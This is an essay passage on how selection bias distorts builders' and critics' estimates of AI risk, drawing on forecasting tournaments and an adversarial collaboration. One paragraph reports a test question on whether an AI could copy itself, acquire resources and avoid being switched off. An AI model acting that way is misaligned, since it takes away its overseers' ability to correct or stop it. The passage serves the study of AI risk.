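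The optimizer's curse applies to builders too. Suppose a developer compares 20 plans for aligning superintelligence, all equally poor, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan it rates highest will look, on average, about 1.9 better than it is. A long search for a safety plan can therefore make a developer more confident even if none of the plans works.

### What an outsider can infer

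In the model of the decision to build, people who refrain also make errors. The table shows each group's average error for different true values of the project.

| True value of building | Share who build | Builders' average error | Average error of those who refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| +1 | 84% | +0.3 | −1.5 |

Builders are always too optimistic on average, and those who refrain are always too pessimistic. Which group is further from the truth depends on whether building is good or bad, which is what the outsider wanted to find out. It would be circular to dismiss either group because selection has distorted its judgement, since that assumes the group has the larger error.

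The outsider could learn a good deal from the share of people able to build advanced AI who choose to do so. If that share were only 16%, and money didn't affect the choice, the model would imply a true value of −1. But nobody has counted the people who could have joined a frontier developer and didn't, and money clearly does affect the choice. Taking the midpoint between the two sides' estimates doesn't solve the problem either, because the distortions are equal only when the true value is zero.

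Knowing about selection should therefore make an outsider less sure of any estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. A builder's confidence and a critic's alarm are both weak evidence, because each may be the reason that person is speaking. Evidence gathered after people have taken sides is less vulnerable to selection. Developers and critics had chosen their positions long before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so it can't have determined who took which side, though they still disagree about what it means.

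### Scoring forecasts and making opponents talk

Selection matters less when people can learn from outcomes, as an oil company can learn from repeatedly overpaying. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in 2022 to compare experts on various threats with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The participants worked in teams and could win money for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

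Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by then, and the experts about 9%, so both groups had underestimated progress. But across all the questions that had been settled, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy showed no clear link with a person's view of the long-term risk. Skill at forecasting next year's AI may give no special insight into whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and a correct forecast that it would could never be scored because no one would be alive to do it.

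The institute also tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on its 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups read and discussed each other's arguments over several weeks, but neither moved much towards the other.

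The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups mostly agreed about the next few years but disagreed about how quickly the world can change and which side has to prove its case, which are harder to settle with an experiment.

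The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' answer and suggests that some of them accept that AI could eventually go terribly wrong but think people will have far longer to prevent it.

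This is some evidence for Trammell's account, because the sceptics heard the whole case and weren't persuaded. It is equally evidence against the view that the pessimists have just never met a good sceptic. But the group had only 22 people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. Superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI, but they have been selected too, for their record on questions about the next few months or years, where the correct forecast is often that nothing dramatic will happen.

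A random sample would avoid both problems. Researchers could draw several hundred people from the membership lists of scientific societies, before asking what they thought about AI, and pay them enough that nearly all would stay to the end. Half would hear the case for danger first and half the case against, and everyone would estimate the danger after each round. If the people who would normally have quit after the first round ended up as worried as the rest, Trammell's filter would explain little of the agreement among those who know the arguments, but if they stayed unconvinced, it would explain a lot of it.
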